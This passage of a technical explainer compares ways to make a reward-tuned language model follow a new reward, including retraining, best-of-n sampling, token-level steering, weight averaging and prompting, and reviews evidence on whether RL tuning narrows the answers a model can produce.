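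A weaker penalty makes the change in reward harder to follow. At β = 0.25, the old tuned model gives answer A with a probability of about 0.0008, so a developer would need about 1,200 samples on average to see A once, compared with 2 from the base model.

For three answers, we can easily make the exact correction by multiplying each tuned probability by exp((r_new − r_old)/β) and rescaling. At β = 1, this turns 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 into 1.32, 0.29 and 0.07, which rescale to the correct 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04. We don't need to have stored the old reward, because we can recover it, apart from a shared constant, by comparing the tuned and base probabilities, much as we can recover differences between action values from a Boltzmann policy. So in this small case we can replace the old reward with the new one in a simple way, contrary to the 2023 claim.

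This is infeasible for a real model because Z is a sum over all possible texts, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. A model also produces its answer one token at a time, so it needs the right probability for the first token before the rest exists. That probability depends on the average of exp(r/β) over every possible continuation.

For example, suppose the base model is equally likely to begin with either of two words. The first word always leads to a reward of 1, and the second leads to a reward of 2 half the time and 0 otherwise. At β = 1, the average of exp(r) is 2.72 for the first word and 4.19 for the second, so the optimal tuned model begins with the second word 61 per cent of the time. These averages serve as a value function for the new reward, and training on the old reward never computed them.

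Korbak and colleagues describe tuning as variational inference, a search for network weights whose outputs come close to π*. The alternative is to sample answers from the base model and filter them, which repeats the calculation for every prompt. Tuning does the calculation during training and stores the result in the weights.

### Five ways to serve a new reward

| Method | Work before the first answer | Work for each answer | Rewards it can follow |
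|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | A tuning run | One answer | Rewards that sampled answers sometimes earn |
| Sample and choose | None, if a way to score answers exists | Several answers, each with a score | Rewards that sampled answers sometimes earn |
| Steer token by token | Usually training a reward model for unfinished text | One answer, with extra computation at each token | Rewards that this model can predict |
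| Average weights | A tuned copy for each basic reward | One answer | Mixtures of the basic rewards |
| Describe the goal in the prompt | Writing the prompt | One answer, with a longer prompt | Goals the model has learned to follow |

An experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, gives an idea of how much computation retraining takes. They tuned a base model with 7 billion parameters on about 7,500 mathematics problems, going through the set about 20 times and sampling eight answers per problem each time. This required roughly 1.1 million sampled answers, plus the updates. With GRPO, a standard policy-gradient method for language models, the share of correct first answers rose from 64.5 to 77.5 per cent on the MATH-500 test, and from 28.5 to 39.6 per cent on harder olympiad problems.

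The untuned base model gave at least one correct answer in two attempts on 76.2 per cent of the MATH-500 problems and 38.5 per cent of the olympiad problems. So if a program can recognise a correct answer, two samples from the base model do almost as well as one from the tuned model. Since tuning saves about one sample per question, the tuned model would have to answer about 1.1 million questions to save as many samples as the tuning run used, and more to offset the computation used for the updates. Retraining may therefore not be worthwhile if the reward will soon change again.

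These figures are for tuning from the base model. Continuing from the old tuned weights could be faster if the old and new rewards are similar, but if they conflict, softmax saturation could make it slower.

### Sampling several answers and choosing

In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n answers to a prompt, scores each with the new reward and returns the highest-scoring one. The result depends heavily on which model is sampled. In the three-answer example, four samples from the base model include answer A 94 per cent of the time. Four samples from the old tuned model include it 55 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 0.3 per cent of the time at β = 0.25.

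A learned reward model makes mistakes, unlike a program that checks solutions. Increasing n, the number of answers sampled, exploits those mistakes more, just as a larger search exploits the errors in a faulty world model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports an experiment with three language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As n grew, the reward model's score for the chosen answer kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell.

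Sriraman and Block (2026) defend best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measure success by win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats another in a direct comparison. They prove that, by this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal in both computation and use of data, under minimal conditions on the quality of the two models. The developer still has to find that n, and can't find it from the reward model's own scores, as the GSM8K experiment showed.

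Best-of-n sampling also fails when all n answers are bad, because it still returns the least bad one. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) addresses this with a reward model that also learns whether an answer is good enough to accept. One version reduced these failures by 70 per cent, and another, set up for speed, ran over 22 per cent faster than ordinary best-of-n.

### Steering each token

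A developer can instead apply the new reward while the model is still producing its answer. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the usual rule. Each possible next token gets the score

log π₀(token | text so far) + w · r(text so far, with the token added)

and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The weight w plays the part of 1/β. The rule has the same form as the formula for π*, but r now has to judge unfinished text. A program that checks the final line of a calculation has no score for its first word.

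One solution is to complete the answer after each candidate token and score the result. With 10 candidates at each step of a 200-token answer, and an average of about 100 tokens left to complete, this requires generating roughly 200,000 extra tokens. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids the completions by training a reward model that scores tokens directly. Each token then needs one pass through the language model and one through the reward model, or 400 passes for the same answer.

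Steering too strongly can make the text incoherent. In experiments on a dataset of human preferences between conversations, *LLMdoctor* (2026) used the ARGS method with 10 candidates per token and a reward weight of w = 1.5. When a weaker model steered a stronger one, the experimenters had to lower w to 0.4 to keep the output coherent. At w = 0.4, a difference of 1 in reward changes the odds between two tokens by a factor of 1.5, compared with 4.5 at w = 1.5.

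The token-level reward model is itself learned and then stored. GenARM, for example, trains one on human preferences between finished answers, according to *TARo* (2026). A new kind of reward would need new preference data and another training run, although the language model could stay the same. *UniARM* (2026) explains that GenARM can also use a list of weights to combine reward models already trained for separate goals. The developer can then change the balance between, say, helpfulness and caution by adjusting the weights, without more training.

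### Averaging the weights of tuned models

A developer can also tune a separate copy of the base model for each basic reward and average the copies' weights. *Rewarded soups*, cited in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization* (2025), uses this approach. The averaged model takes no longer to run than one of the copies.

This can work because, by the formula for π*, the logarithm of each tuned probability is the base model's logarithm plus r/β, minus a constant. Averaging the logarithms from two tuned models therefore averages their rewards, and rescaling gives the best model for the average reward. In the three-answer example, the average of the old and new rewards is 1 for every answer, so the best model is the base model. Averaging the logarithms of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 with those of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04, then rescaling, gives the base model's probabilities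 of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Averaging weights has exactly this effect if the model has one adjustable logit for each complete answer. In a real network, the output is a nonlinear function of the weights, so the effect is approximate, and the approximation should be better when the tuned copies are close together. The probabilities of the possible tokens at each position also have to add up to 1, so averaging them token by token doesn't quite average the probabilities of whole answers. Averaged policies in ordinary reinforcement learning have a similar fault.

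As in the Reward Bases model, the result only covers mixtures of the basic rewards, so a developer with copies tuned for politeness and for brevity cannot combine them to get a model tuned for accurate arithmetic.

### Describing the goal in the prompt

A prompt can serve as the goal input that an ordinary policy network lacks. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how much base models gain from instructions without any change to their weights. They gave eight base models a simple system prompt and made the tool-call parser accept more variations in format. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved across three tests of tool use.

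| Test | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | At least one of 32 attempts, before | At least one of 32 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 5.6 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 49.1 |
| WebShop | 6.3 | 9.7 | 39.5 | 49.2 |
| ACEBench | 44.2 | 42.6 | 89.3 | 87.7 |

The changes make the input only slightly longer, and the gain on BFCL is large, though part of it may come from the more tolerant program. The same changes worsened models that had already gone through post-training (tuning after the base model), so a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

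An old reward can also override a prompt. Suppose developers tuned a model with a reward that deducts 2 points from every long answer, whatever the prompt. When a user asks for a long answer, the base model gives one with probability 0.9. The best tuned model gives one with probability 0.55 at β = 1 and 0.003 at β = 0.25. If the reward had depended on how well the answer followed the prompt, tuning would have made the model more responsive to such requests.

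Developers can also train a model to respond to descriptions of reward. Rewards-in-Context, one of several such methods cited in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026), puts the desired reward levels in the prompt. The range of goals used in training limits what a developer can ask for later, as with other networks that take a goal as input.

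### Whether tuning narrows what a model can produce

Best-of-n sampling and further tuning both depend on the model sometimes producing a good answer. Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning changes the range of answers a model can produce. They usually measure this range with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions tuned on automatically checked answers. The tuned models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that tuning makes a model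 find its existing solutions more often but doesn't create new ones. The base model also assigned high probability to the tuned model's solutions, which supports this view. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts.

Oh and colleagues found the same crossover on tasks that require a model to use tools over several turns. Each version of Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model made 128 attempts at every WebShop task. Post-training raised the share of tasks the model always solved from 0 to 26 per cent, but also raised the share it never solved from 12.4 to 44 per cent. These models had gone through full post-training, which may include learning from examples as well as reinforcement learning, so we can't attribute the whole loss to reinforcement learning. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) notes that researchers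 disagree about which kind of post-training causes narrowing, and even about whether post-training narrows or widens the range.

A common objection is that a base model may reach correct answers by luck. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a correct answer only if another language model judged the reasoning correct. On this measure, the tuned model they tested did better than its base model at every k up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky answers by reading solutions to the hardest school problems that each model solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the tuned model's 25. The sample is small and school problems are easy, so guessing may still explain part of the crossover on harder mathematics. It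 is a poor explanation for the results on code, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

Chen and colleagues argue that the decline in pass@k hides some real gains. They found that tuning made the model able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, though it made a larger number of other problems unsolvable. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This is good evidence that the decline depends on how developers tune the model. It is weaker evidence that tuning creates entirely new abilities, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row.

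Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released tuned models with their starting models, all of which already produced long reasoning. Most of the gain came from finishing within the token limit or from being right more often. Problems that only the tuned model could solve, minus those that only the starting model could solve, added at most 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only a tuned model had solved in eight attempts each, only 3.5 per cent held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

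Reinforcement learning may still teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked problems reached 69 per cent accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40 per cent after ordinary training. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended this skill to longer chains only if earlier training had included some examples of chaining. Without them, a model that had the separate skills did not improve. These results fit the consensus described in a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), that tuning mostly sharpens what a base model can already do but may add new behaviour near the edge of its ability.

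Dymetman's analysis suggests why narrowing occurs. If every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer 0, a model that always gives the same correct answer earns as much reward as one that gives several. Only the penalty gives a reason to keep the others, and as β approaches 0, π* approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed and the proportions among its correct ones unchanged. But a real network may be unable to represent that distribution. In Dymetman's example with three correct answers, one model is right 93 per cent of the time and keeps the base model's proportions. Another is right 98 per cent of the time but gives a single answer in 88 per cent of cases. Once β falls below about 0.06, the second model has the higher penalised reward.

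In practice, developers often use a very small penalty or none. Yue and colleagues tried a coefficient of 0.001 and found that pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty, so a small penalty doesn't reliably preserve variety.

### What narrowing implies for a later change of reward

These experiments use correctness as the reward in both tuning and testing. They show that a tuned model can lose correct solutions, but they don't measure how easily it would follow a different reward. If the new reward favours short proofs, for example, the developer needs to know how often the tuned model produces a short, correct proof. That probability could fall to almost 0 without changing pass@k, and it could also rise even if pass@k fell.

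The tuned model may still have a low probability of producing a solution that is missing from 256 samples. A new reward could raise that probability again, but only after training has sampled the solution, which could take a long time. Starting from the base model is faster if the base model produces the solution more often. If neither model produces it, the developer needs examples from people or from a stronger model.

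A direct test would tune one copy of a base model to the old reward and then the new one, tune another copy only to the new reward, and compare their progress. Until someone runs this test with conflicting rewards, a developer who expects a change can at least save intermediate versions. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, increasing the passes through the training problems from 5 to 20 raised the average pass@1 on two difficult tests only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. The version saved after 5 passes had almost all the benefit of tuning and kept more alternative solutions that tuning to a new reward could reinforce.
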